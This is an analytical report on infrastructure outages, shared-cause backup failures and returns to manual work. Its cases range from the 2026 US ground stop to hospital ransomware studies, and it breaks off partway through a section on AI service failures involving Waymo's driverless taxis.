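The BEA notes that thousands of flights a year safely cross the storm belt where flight 447 crashed. Most of those crews never had to take over, but other crews had lost their airspeed readings before 2009 and survived to report it. The fault was therefore survivable, and the accident alone does not show what share of crews would have coped.

Studying only the failures also makes it hard to tell which habits are dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that operators try to take over 1,000 times and fail 5 times. Investigators examine the 5 failures and find that the operators skipped a cross-check in 4 of them. If operators also skipped it in 796 of the 995 successes, the rate would be 80 per cent in both groups, and the habit would have made no measurable difference. The Royal Majesty's officers had probably relied on the satellite receiver in much the same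 way on many voyages that ended safely in Boston.

An investigation can still show how a habit becomes dangerous. A navigator who marks a chart from a faulty receiver cannot discover the fault that way, however many voyages end well. Accident reports are strong evidence of how such habits lead to accidents but weak evidence of how often they do, because successes are rarely recorded in similar detail. The night the London staff worked on paper is known in detail only because an inquiry was already examining the surrounding failures.

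Hindsight also affects the findings. Readers of the NTSB's account know that the red lights were on Nantucket, but the second officer saw them while a screen beside him showed the ship on course. The NTSB listed what he "should have" done, such as widening the radar's range, which would have shown him the island. However, it thought it reasonable that he had not responded to a radio call in which a fishing boat gave the ship's true position nearly two hours before the grounding. The boat's crew had mixed their calls with conversation in Portuguese and conveyed no urgency.

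Claims about what would have prevented an accident also vary in strength. Charts and the ship's draught indicate that the water was shallow enough to set off the depth alarm, at its normal setting, perhaps 40 minutes before the ship ran aground. The claim that the alarm would have saved the ship is weaker, because it also depends on whether an officer who had ignored several other warnings would have acted on this one.

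Even deciding what to call a cause takes judgement. NERC, the council that set the voluntary grid standards, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and blames the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. This directs attention to things that somebody can correct, but it can also make a confusing afternoon look like a series of plain mistakes. London's managers had blamed ambulance crews for deliberately misusing the new system. The inquiry found no direct evidence of this, and judged from the circumstantial evidence that misuse could have been only one of many contributing factors. The BEA described the pilots' initial surprise as a normal reaction for any crew. It found the pilot's persistence in pulling the nose up much harder to explain and offered several possible reasons without choosing between them.

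## Outages in which a system and its backup failed together

In the 2003 blackout, one fault stopped both of FirstEnergy's alarm servers. Such common-cause failures can remove most of the benefit of a backup.

### How much a shared fault matters

Suppose a control room has two data lines, each out of service 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at the same time 0.01 per cent of the time (1 per cent of 1 per cent), or about 53 minutes a year.

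If a tenth of each line's downtime comes from events that stop both lines, such as a fire in the room where they meet, those events alone put both lines out of service 0.1 per cent of the time. The rest of each line's downtime, 0.9 per cent, is still independent and overlaps only 0.008 per cent of the time. In total, both lines are down about 0.11 per cent of the time, or nine and a half hours a year, which is about eleven times as long as if all their failures were independent.

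The second line is still well worth having, because a single line would be down for more than 87 hours a year. A third line adds little if the same events stop it too, since the control room would still be cut off for almost nine hours a year. Halving the share of failures that stop both lines, from a tenth to a twentieth, would reduce that to about five hours. Moving the second line to another street may therefore prevent more downtime than buying a third.

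A line that is down 1 per cent of the time has the same maintenance record whether it fails alone or together with the other lines, and testing the lines one at a time only confirms that each works. To find shared causes of failure before an outage, engineers have to trace what the lines have in common, such as ducts, power supplies, software and maintenance staff.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

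The nationwide ground stop of November 2026 began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that has run the FAA's telecommunications network since 2002, was replacing a copper line there with optical fibre. The work included installing a router to connect older parts of the network with newer ones. (Its maker, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, or HPE, says the device is not strictly a router, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.)

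Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress a preliminary account on 1 December (*FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, Associated Press, via WSVN). An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When he returned on 13 November, he again had trouble configuring it because the main fibre line had a fault he did not know about. Bedford said the technician eventually "forced it through". This set off a flood of messages on the backup copper line, which spread across the network.

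Older equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to the FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA traced the connection attempts to El Dorado and to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The instability affected 17 of the 22 en route centres and several facilities that guide aircraft near airports. Controllers reported intermittent radar and radio signals on both their primary and backup lines, according to the Associated Press report in Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

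The problem began at 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time, and the FAA stopped departures at about 3:54, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*. The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked traffic from the two sites, and flights resumed at 8:15.

The backup failed in two ways. At El Dorado the copper line worked, but it gave the bad traffic a route into the rest of the network. At the control centres, the primary and backup lines apparently depended on the same overloaded routers. A second line protects against a break in the first, but not against harmful traffic that both can carry. Bedford told Congress that the failure had exposed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026) report in *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* that Air Space Intelligence denied its SMART tool had any part in the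 failure.

Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures, and controllers used the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked to bring them down safely, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Critical military, police and emergency flights continued. By 7:05 p.m., 670 aircraft had returned to the airport they had left and another 157 had landed somewhere other than their destination.

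Stopping departures was itself a fallback, because it kept most aircraft at the gate and reduced traffic to what a weakened network could handle.

### Counting the cancelled flights

Published counts of cancelled flights range from 7,000 to more than 18,000, mostly because they cover different periods and flights. The lowest is from the tracking service FlightAware at 9 p.m. on Friday, when airlines were still cancelling flights. By early Saturday, its total for Friday had reached 9,132.

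The FAA later put Friday's total at about 12,462, including 9,082 by major airlines. The major-airline figure is only 50 below FlightAware's total, so most of the other 3,380 were probably flights by smaller operators that FlightAware did not count.

Reuters gives more than 18,000 cancellations over three days, in The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites more than 5,000 for Saturday. Adding the FAA's count for Friday gives about 17,500, close to the Reuters total.

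The FAA's figure is the broadest count for the day, but it overstates the effect of the ground stop because airlines cancel some flights every day for other reasons. Reuters also reports that the stop disrupted more than 1.5 million passengers. The analytics firm Cirium gave the same number for everyone booked on flights due to leave US airports after 4 p.m. on Friday. If Reuters took its figure from Cirium, it includes people whose flights left on time after the airspace reopened.

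### Who was responsible

The parties agree that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network but disagree about who caused it. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said it had asked the manufacturer to change its software. HPE replied that its device had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it and that HPE does not make the router that needs the change (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Cisco, which made the network's older routers, had not commented by 1 December.

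Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured a sound router. ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) notes that this differed somewhat from Bedford's testimony about a faulty fibre line. Duffy also said that L3Harris had not monitored the network adequately or handed over its logs. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, the company answered that FAA officials had been reading the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. Duffy conceded that the FAA should have supervised L3Harris better, and asked his department's inspector general to examine both the agency and the company.

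Much of this could be true at once. A faulty line could have prevented the router from configuring itself, forcing the installation could have set off the messages, and the older routers could have handled them badly. The dispute is largely about who is to blame, and everyone involved has an interest in the answer. The companies have contracts and reputations at stake, and Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion, nearly twice his earlier request.

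The outage began when a technician installed new equipment. Duffy first attributed it to the system's age, which may explain why the older equipment failed. Replacing the network could eventually remove that weakness, but the work will create more opportunities for the same kind of failure. A similar error had occurred in 2009, when a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The FAA then introduced safeguards for changes to the network, but Bedford told Congress he did not think they had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

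### Two cut cables in Dallas

In September 2025, accidental cuts to two fibre-optic cables disabled both the primary and the secondary data paths for the Dallas area's radar, radio and computer systems. Departures stopped for about five hours at Dallas-Fort Worth and Dallas Love Field, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. The FAA found another way to release flights from their gates, but American Airlines described it as extremely slow. The airline cancelled more than 530 flights that day.

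The FAA blamed the telephone company Frontier for the failed data service and L3Harris for not making sure that the backups worked. It also blamed outdated infrastructure, as it did again 14 months later. That explanation is less convincing for this outage, because the severed cables were optical fibre, which the FAA was installing to replace copper. Newer equipment might make it easier to send the data by a third route, but only where one exists.

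If the two cables ran through the same trench, one digger could have cut both. Or they may have been well apart, and one had already broken without anyone noticing when the second was cut. The fault in the main line at El Dorado also went unnoticed. An operator therefore needs an alarm for the loss of a backup, even while the service is working normally.

### Needing the network to repair the network

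On 8 July 2022 the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers lost its mobile, home telephone and internet services across the country for about a day, cutting off more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners, a consultancy that investigated for Canada's telecommunications regulator, traced the failure to the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, when staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the routers at the core of the network. These routers received far more than they could process and crashed.

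Rogers ran its mobile and fixed-line services through the same core network. When that core failed, households that kept a Rogers mobile phone in case their Rogers internet connection failed lost both. Many shops could not take debit cards, because Interac, which runs Canada's debit card payments, relied on Rogers too. Interac said afterwards that it would add another supplier.

The engineers who had to repair the network also depended on it. They normally reached the routers through a management network that ran over the failed core, and many of them used Rogers phones and internet connections. Some had to travel to the equipment. According to Xona, staff took about 14 hours to reach the error logs that helped them find the cause.

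The outage also affected emergency calls. A mobile phone that finds no signal from its own company can usually call the emergency number through a competitor. But the Rogers towers were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete a call. Shutting the towers down completely would probably have let these customers reach emergency services through another network.

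Rogers later began separating its mobile and fixed-line cores and building an independent management network. The management network is the more relevant measure for a waterworks or a power company, where crews may need mobile phones to coordinate manual operation. Mobile phone masts in turn need electricity, so a plan for losing either power or mobile service has to assume that the other may also be down.

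### One update on 8.5 million computers

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sends frequent updates to software that watches customers' computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it released an update that made Windows machines crash, then crash again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. But these were concentrated in large organisations, and the crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters on the same day.

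These organisations had little in common except a supplier. Many had spare computers, but a spare that ran the same software and received the same update crashed too. The spares would probably have worked well after a broken disk or a power cut.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed could not download a correction. In many cases a technician had to start each computer in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If a disk was encrypted, the technician also needed a recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed. In a hypothetical organisation with 10,000 crashed machines, ten technicians spending 15 minutes on each machine would need 250 hours to repair them all. The pumping crew described earlier had the same difficulty with three stations at once.

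### A fire, and files without a copy

On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. The batteries were meant to keep the servers running in a power cut, and workers were moving them away from the servers when the fire started. It burned for about 22 hours. The government first said 647 of its systems had stopped and later raised the number to 709. The fire damaged 96 of them, and staff shut down the rest. Nearly two weeks later, fewer than a third were working again.

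The fire destroyed an online drive at the centre where officials stored their working files, about 858 terabytes in all. The files could not be restored because there was no other copy. The government said the drive had been too large to back up. Many other systems did have copies of their data, but those copies could serve as a fallback only if servers, software and staff were available to run the systems elsewhere.

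After a fire at a private data centre disabled the KakaoTalk messaging service in October 2022, the government centre's managers had said that it could recover from a disaster of its own within three hours. That promise resembles the plans that Clarke called fantasy documents, since the centre had never had to switch so many systems at once. After the government's network failed in November 2023, the state auditor had examined the centre and criticised its slow response to alarms and its handling of ageing equipment. Neither criticism concerned the missing copy, which suggests that an audit prompted by one failure may miss weaknesses that could cause a different one.

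The Daejeon batteries are also an example of Sagan's first warning about redundancy, that an added component can disable the one it protects. Putting them in a separate room, as the workers were trying to do, would have removed that danger and still protected the servers from power cuts. Removing them altogether would have been wrong, because the servers would then have stopped in any power cut.

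### Why earlier successes proved little

Technicians had installed the same type of device on the FAA's network at least 68 times without trouble before El Dorado. Rogers had lowered its risk rating for its upgrade from high to low because the five phases it had completed went well. Several earlier CrowdStrike updates of the same kind had caused no crashes.

Like the water company's quiet years, a run of successful installations is weak evidence of safety. After 68 installations without a national outage, the chance that any one installation will cause one could still be as high as about 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

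This arithmetic also assumes that all the installations were alike, and they probably were not. By Bedford's account, the flood required a new router, a faulty main fibre line and a working copper backup at the same site. If the fibre was sound at the other 68 sites, those installations did not test that combination. CrowdStrike's analysis found a similar untested condition. The software supplied 20 pieces of information, but the faulty update required it to check a 21st. Earlier updates had allowed any value for the 21st item, so the software never tried to read it.

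Four of the five outages, all but the one in Dallas, began during planned work. Engineers can limit the damage by changing one half of a system, waiting, and changing the other half only when the first has proved stable. Staging the change this way would have left many CrowdStrike customers with working spares. It would have helped less at El Dorado, where a single new router disturbed the whole network.

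### What outage reports leave out

Outage reports, like accident investigations, seldom cover the cases in which a backup worked. In the example of the two data lines, the second line is available for about 89 of every 100 hours that the first is down, but someone who read only outage reports would conclude that the second always fails when the first does.

For the same reason, five famous outages cannot show how often a backup fails when its main system does. A utility could estimate this from its own records by counting every failure of a main system, including those customers never noticed, and checking how often the backup was down too. The estimate would be rough, because such joint failures are rare, but it would be better than assuming there are none.

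The public accounts of the ground stop also cover routers and cancelled flights much more fully than the work of controllers. They report that aircraft landed safely, but not how many aircraft each controller handled with a failing radar feed, whether any came too close together, or how staff decided which display to trust. An organisation planning its own fallback needs these details more than the name of the supplier at fault. The inspector general's investigation may provide some of them, although Duffy's request focused on the contractor and the FAA's supervision of it.

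### Are outages becoming more common?

Several large failures in a short time don't necessarily mean that outages are increasing. In the week of the ground stop, failures also affected banks and Microsoft services. Rob Karas, an official at CISA, had his team compare network outages in that week with those in the previous 52. He said on 18 November that outages were "up a little bit" but not significantly, according to MeriTalk (2026).

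This comparison is a useful check on the headlines, but it shows only that one week was fairly normal for its year, not whether that year was worse than earlier ones. Karas gave no figures, and he acknowledged that the ground stop and the Microsoft failure were big events. A simple count of outages would give either one no more weight than a small company losing its connection.

Nationwide ground stops are too rare to establish a trend. There have been two since the attacks of September 2001, in January 2023 and November 2026. Two events occurring at random times over 25 years would fall within four years of each other about 29 per cent of the time, so the short gap between these two ground stops is weak evidence that they are part of a trend.

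The number of outages could even fall while the danger grows. Suppose that 100 hospitals each have their own software supplier, and that each supplier fails once in ten years. The result is about ten outages a year, and each time 99 other hospitals can take patients. If all 100 then move to one supplier that is just as reliable, there will be one outage in ten years, but it will stop every hospital on the same day. The average hospital is without its software exactly as often as before. (Customers who share an AI provider run the same risk, as in the AI outage of 3 September 2026.)

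A better measure would multiply the number of people who lose a service by the hours they go without it, and separately count those who had no alternative nearby. For the 100 hospitals, the total of lost hours would be the same before and after the change, but far more people would have no alternative nearby after it.

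## Forced returns to manual work, and how much service they kept going

The hours of service that people lose in an outage also depend on how much of the work staff can do by hand until the system returns. No company would shut down a power grid's controls or a hospital's records just to find out, but attacks and software faults have sometimes forced the test on them. Such events are natural experiments, because something outside the organisation's control removes the automation on a day that nobody there chose. (The Pentagon's removal of the AI model Claude was different, because the customer decided on it.)

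Figures for how much service continued are available from four sources: the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity companies, the 2019 attack on the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, the 2023 failure of the UK's flight planning system, and studies of hospitals that lost their electronic records. Only some of the hospital studies have a comparison group. The other figures measure service against the organisation's own normal output, and an attack may disable email and telephones as well as the control system, so they cannot isolate the effect of losing automation.

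### Ukraine's power grid, 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders took remote control of the systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect substations to the grid. They struck all three companies within 30 minutes, and about 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours, as SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports. (SANS trains cybersecurity staff, and E-ISAC shares warnings among North American electricity companies.)

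The control software was still infected, so the companies sent crews to the substations, where they switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS puts the time to restore all service at three to six hours. That comes to between 675,000 and 1.35 million customer-hours without electricity.

The companies restored customers' normal supply before they regained normal control of the grid. Two months later they were still running under what CISA called constrained operations. A grid in that state can deliver power as usual, but operators may respond slowly to the next fault because someone has to drive to the substation. SANS praised the Ukrainian operators but warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

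The number of crews matters as much as the switches. Suppose a crew needs an hour for each substation, including the drive. Ten crews could reconnect 30 substations in three hours. If the company had cut back to three crews because it could normally operate the breakers remotely, the same work would take ten hours. The kind of attack also helped, because closing a breaker by hand restores power only if the lines and transformers behind it still work.

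### Norsk Hydro, 2019

On 19 March 2019 ransomware, which locks files so that attackers can demand payment, spread through Norsk Hydro's computers worldwide. Four of its five business areas kept producing at close to normal levels, though the company says this took labour-intensive workarounds and manual procedures. It ran its smelters partly by hand to keep the attack from reaching them.

The fifth area, Extruded Solutions, shapes aluminium into parts for carmakers, builders and others. It had to shut plants, and two days after the attack it was running at half its capacity, according to Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019). AlCircle's *Hydro’s Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity* reports that it was at 60 per cent on 25 March. On 26 March three of the division's four units reached 70 to 80 per cent, and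 by 5 April they were at about 90 per cent, according to Norsk Hydro.

The fourth unit, Building Systems, was still almost at a standstill a week after the attack. Two days later it had reached only 40 to 50 per cent, as Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* shows. After five weeks the whole division was producing about 85 per cent of its normal output and still relied on workarounds, according to Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019).

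The product probably explains much of the difference. A smelter makes similar metal every day, so experienced staff can keep it going without the order system. An extrusion plant makes many different shapes for many customers, and its staff cannot cut a part if the only record of its dimensions is on a locked computer. Printing the week's orders might therefore protect such a plant more than teaching staff to run the presses by hand.

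Norsk Hydro initially estimated that the first full week cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, or about $40 million. Output figures alone make the recovery look better than it was, because a plant at 90 per cent of normal output may need far more than 90 per cent of its normal labour.

### UK air traffic control, 2023

NATS (En Route) plc, or NERL, controls aircraft flying over the UK. Its flight planning system works out which part of each flight's planned route crosses UK airspace and passes the details to controllers. On the morning of 28 August 2023, the system could not process the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs what happened.

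The software searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, and would accept only a point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates and chose DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But in the original plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft seemed to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The software shut itself off to avoid sending controllers false data. A backup running the same software then received the same plan and shut down too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

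Staff could still type in flight plans, but NERL had provided only seven terminals at its main centre, enough to correct the few plans that the software normally rejected. The system typically handled 800 plans an hour in a busy period, and staff could enter about 60 by hand, or 7.5 per cent. NERL's other centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter a complete plan.

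Controllers always have flight data for the next four hours, but it goes out of date as aircraft change speed, height or route, and NERL estimates that staff can keep up with the changes for only about two hours. NERL limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11 a.m., 60 from 12.20 p.m. and 30 from 1 p.m. The limit of 30 was lower than the number of plans staff could type in an hour, because they had to concentrate on updating flights already in the air. The last restrictions ended at 6.03 p.m.

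The fallback kept people safe, and the review found no safety incident that resulted directly from the failure. But the disruption affected more than 700,000 people, including about 300,000 with cancelled flights and 95,000 who waited more than three hours. The review estimates the total cost at about £75 million to £100 million.

NERL told the review panel that manual entry could reach 80 per cent of the system's capacity only with about 200 more staff, on duty around the clock for the seven busiest months. They would cost £10.75 million a year and, even if they prevented the entire loss, would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NERL also argued that so much typing would introduce too many errors to be safe. The panel accepted that the extra staff were not justified, but asked NERL to look for smaller improvements.

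Money would have been better spent on ending the failure sooner. NERL's engineers did not ask the software's manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes. An engineer who had to restart the system in person took an hour and a half to arrive, because NERL had scheduled the engineer to be on call at home for the public holiday.

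### Why disruption outlasts the fault

Whatever staff cannot handle by hand waits for the system to return, along with the new work that keeps arriving. Suppose an office receives 100 jobs an hour, its staff can handle 20 by hand, and its system is out for five hours. The backlog grows by 80 jobs an hour and reaches 400. If the restored system can process 120 jobs an hour, 100 of those go to new arrivals and only 20 reduce the backlog, so clearing it takes 20 hours. In general:

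time to clear = (arrivals − manual rate) × length of outage ÷ (restored capacity − arrivals)

If the office handles jobs in the order they arrive, jobs wait a total of 5,000 hours during those 25 hours of disruption, or two hours each on average. Four-fifths of the waiting happens after the system is working again. If the outage lasted ten hours instead of five, the backlog would take 40 hours to clear and the total waiting would quadruple.

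The formula also helps compare remedies. Doubling the manual rate to 40 jobs an hour would cut the time to clear the backlog from 20 hours to 15, and ending the outage an hour sooner would cut it to 16. Raising the restored capacity to 140 jobs an hour would cut it to 10. An office whose system has no spare capacity would never clear the backlog unless demand fell.

NERL lifted its August 2023 restrictions on Monday evening, but the last passengers didn't complete their journeys until the following weekend. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, and some crews had run out of permitted working hours. Airlines also had very little spare capacity that month, and later flights were nearly full. If flights normally leave with nine-tenths of their seats taken, the passengers from one cancelled flight need the empty seats on nine others.

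Real backlogs can be worse than the formula predicts, because it doesn't account for work changing while it waits. Airlines often change their flight plans to get around a disruption, which gives staff more to type when they are already behind. Airlines and airports also could not question NERL directly until more than three hours after the failure, and most told the panel that an earlier warning would have helped them prepare. The formula is most misleading in a hospital, where patients may get worse while they wait.

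### Hospitals without electronic records

Hospitals hit by ransomware usually go back to paper, but paper is better for recording new information than for recovering old records. Employees of an American hospital chain attacked in 2020 said they used paper for everything and couldn't access patients' histories, X-rays or scans.

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, measured the effects of attacks on hospitals using claims to Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Their data cover 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021, according to an earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay). They compared each attacked hospital with others in the same state but outside its local market, because nearby hospitals might be treating its patients.

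At hospitals hit by ransomware, the number of patients fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. In the earlier draft, the largest losses were in ambulance arrivals, which fell by 26 per cent, and outpatient revenue from imaging, which fell by 44 per cent. The number of clinicians at work did not change measurably, so there were more clinicians per patient, but many of those clinicians lacked the equipment or information they needed.

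#### Deaths

To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with those who had left during the previous five weeks. Patients present on any given day tend to be sicker, because serious cases stay longer. Even at matched hospitals that were not attacked, patients present on the same date were nearly 3 percentage points more likely to die than those who had already left. The researchers therefore measured how much wider this gap was at the attacked hospitals.

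The death rate among patients already admitted rose by an estimated 1.27 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.74 per cent, according to the appendix by Neprash and colleagues. A second comparison, with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, gave 1.40 points. These are increases of 34 and 38 per cent, or about 13 to 14 additional deaths for every 1,000 such patients. Allowing for chance, the true number could be from about 4 to 23. Adjusting for patients' age and illness made little difference to either estimate, and leaving out the two largest attacks reduced both only slightly.

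This is good evidence that losing records and equipment can kill patients, because the timing of attacks did not appear to depend on how well a hospital was doing. The size of the effect is less certain. The first comparison in the draft by McGlave and colleagues gave only 0.77 points, and chance alone would produce a result that large about 7 per cent of the time. The published version uses a more closely matched group of hospitals, which may explain the change.

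The draft also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Attacks may therefore have changed when or where some patients died, or the 30-day measure may have been too imprecise to show the additional deaths. Deaths rose less among patients who arrived during an attack than among those already admitted. This may be because paper works better for new patients than for those whose treatment depends on a locked record, but hospitals also turned some patients away, so the two groups are hard to compare.

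#### Patients who went elsewhere

Much of the missing demand moved to other hospitals. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) found a slower decline after attacks in California than in the Medicare data. Emergency visits and admissions at the targeted hospitals fell by about 8 per cent in the first week and 16 per cent in the second, and took up to eight weeks to recover, according to HealthDay's *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*. Emergency visits to nearby hospitals rose by as much as 7 per cent.

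Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, but their estimate for the nearest neighbour was too imprecise to rule out an increase of nearly one percentage point. The finding therefore does not show that these hospitals coped without harm.

Rural patients have fewer alternatives when their hospital is attacked. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) found that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further from rural hospitals than from urban ones, in travel time and distance. Emergency visits fell by 10 per cent at rural hospitals and 19 per cent at urban ones. The smaller decline could mean that rural patients had nowhere else to go, not necessarily that rural hospitals were more resilient.

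#### Harms that averages miss

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 316 harms, 132 from a review of 59 studies from 13 countries and 184 from posts on Reddit patient forums. Those most at risk included patients who need treatment within minutes or hours, such as those with strokes or major injuries, and patients whose care depends heavily on computers, such as those with cancer. The catalogue shows what can go wrong, from silent ward alarms to doors that would not open, but not how often these failures happen. The studies measured such different things that Straw and colleagues did not combine them into a single estimate.

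Hospitals cannot run radiotherapy on paper. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, from an association of medical physicists, describes attacks on a supplier whose online storage served more than 40 healthcare systems. One of these systems, Yale New Haven Health, had to stop treating more than 200 people with cancer for over a week and sent patients to nearby hospitals. Its staff still knew how to give the treatment, but they could not do so without the supplier's data.

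### What made a return possible

| Case | Service kept going | Duration | Staff | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | None for affected customers, then normal supply | 3 to 6 hours without power, then at least two months of constrained operation | Crews sent to substations | About 225,000 customers without power |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Close to normal in four areas; half in the fifth, rising to about 85–90% | More than five weeks in the worst-hit area | More labour for the same output | About $40 million in the first full week |
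| UK flight plans, 2023 | About 7.5% of normal processing | About seven hours of restrictions, then days of delays | Seven terminals; 200 more staff for 80% | Over 700,000 journeys disrupted, no safety incidents |
| US hospitals, 2016–2021 | 76–83% of patients in the first week | Up to three weeks | About the usual number of clinicians | About 13–14 more deaths per 1,000 patients already admitted |

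The share of service kept going is a poor guide to harm. NERL processed less than a tenth of its usual flight plans and nobody was hurt, whereas hospitals kept treating about four-fifths of their patients and more of those patients died than usual. Patients in intensive care cannot wait safely the way aircraft at a gate can. A hospital could therefore meet a target of 80 per cent of normal volume and still fail the patients who most need help.

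Returns to manual work went best where demand could wait or go elsewhere. They also needed equipment that worked without the failed system and people who knew the work. Ukraine's crews could close breakers by hand, but NERL's seven terminals were designed for a much smaller job. Prestwick's terminals were of little use without trained staff.

These explanations rest on a few cases that differ in many other ways. For example, Ukraine's companies might have recovered as quickly with newer equipment that had a local switch. The cases are more useful for identifying what a particular manual fallback depends on than for predicting how well the next one will work.

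### Whether those conditions will last

Organisations usually get rid of old equipment when they modernise, but a substation can keep hand controls on its breakers at little cost, and maintenance crews have their own reasons to want them. Keeping the crews is harder, because remote control saves money largely by making them unnecessary on ordinary days.

Knowledge is likely to go sooner, since people retire even when nobody replaces the equipment, and the skills of those who stay decay. The UK review found that effectively all the staff who understand NERL's old flight data systems will have retired by 2030. NERL plans to introduce a replacement that year, but had hoped to do so in the 2000s. If the project slips again, NERL may have to run the old systems without the people who know how to repair them. Hospitals have a similar problem, because a nurse who trained entirely on electronic records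 has no paper routine to remember. Nurses can learn one through practice, but only if the hospital sets aside time for it.

Whether demand can wait depends partly on the service, and a stroke is urgent whatever technology a hospital uses. But organisations often use better software to run with less slack, for instance by filling more seats or holding less stock, and then a backlog takes longer to clear. Hospitals that share a supplier may also be unable to take each other's patients if that supplier fails.

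In all four cases the software had taken over work that people once did without it, or could still do slowly. Some newer systems do work that no person ever did, such as ERCOT's forecasts of the charge in the grid's batteries. If such a forecast fails, staff have no old routine to return to, so the operator has to provide a simpler method, such as a fixed reserve of power, before it relies on the forecast.

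## AI services that failed or were withdrawn

AI services in everyday use have also stopped working, and three cases from 2025 and 2026 show what people had to fall back on. A power cut in San Francisco stranded driverless taxis, three AI developers had outages on the same day, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using one developer's model. These cases provide evidence on how many people it takes to help an AI service when it has problems, and how easily one AI supplier can replace another. Three cases are too few to give a failure rate, many of the figures come from the companies themselves, and none of the cases involved an AI running a whole utility.

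### San Francisco's driverless taxis, December 2025

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time.

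A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

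The people who answer are called remote assistance agents. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. A car sends a question, an agent replies, and the car's software can use or reject the advice. This reverses the arrangement at ERCOT or the FAA, where software advises and a person decides.

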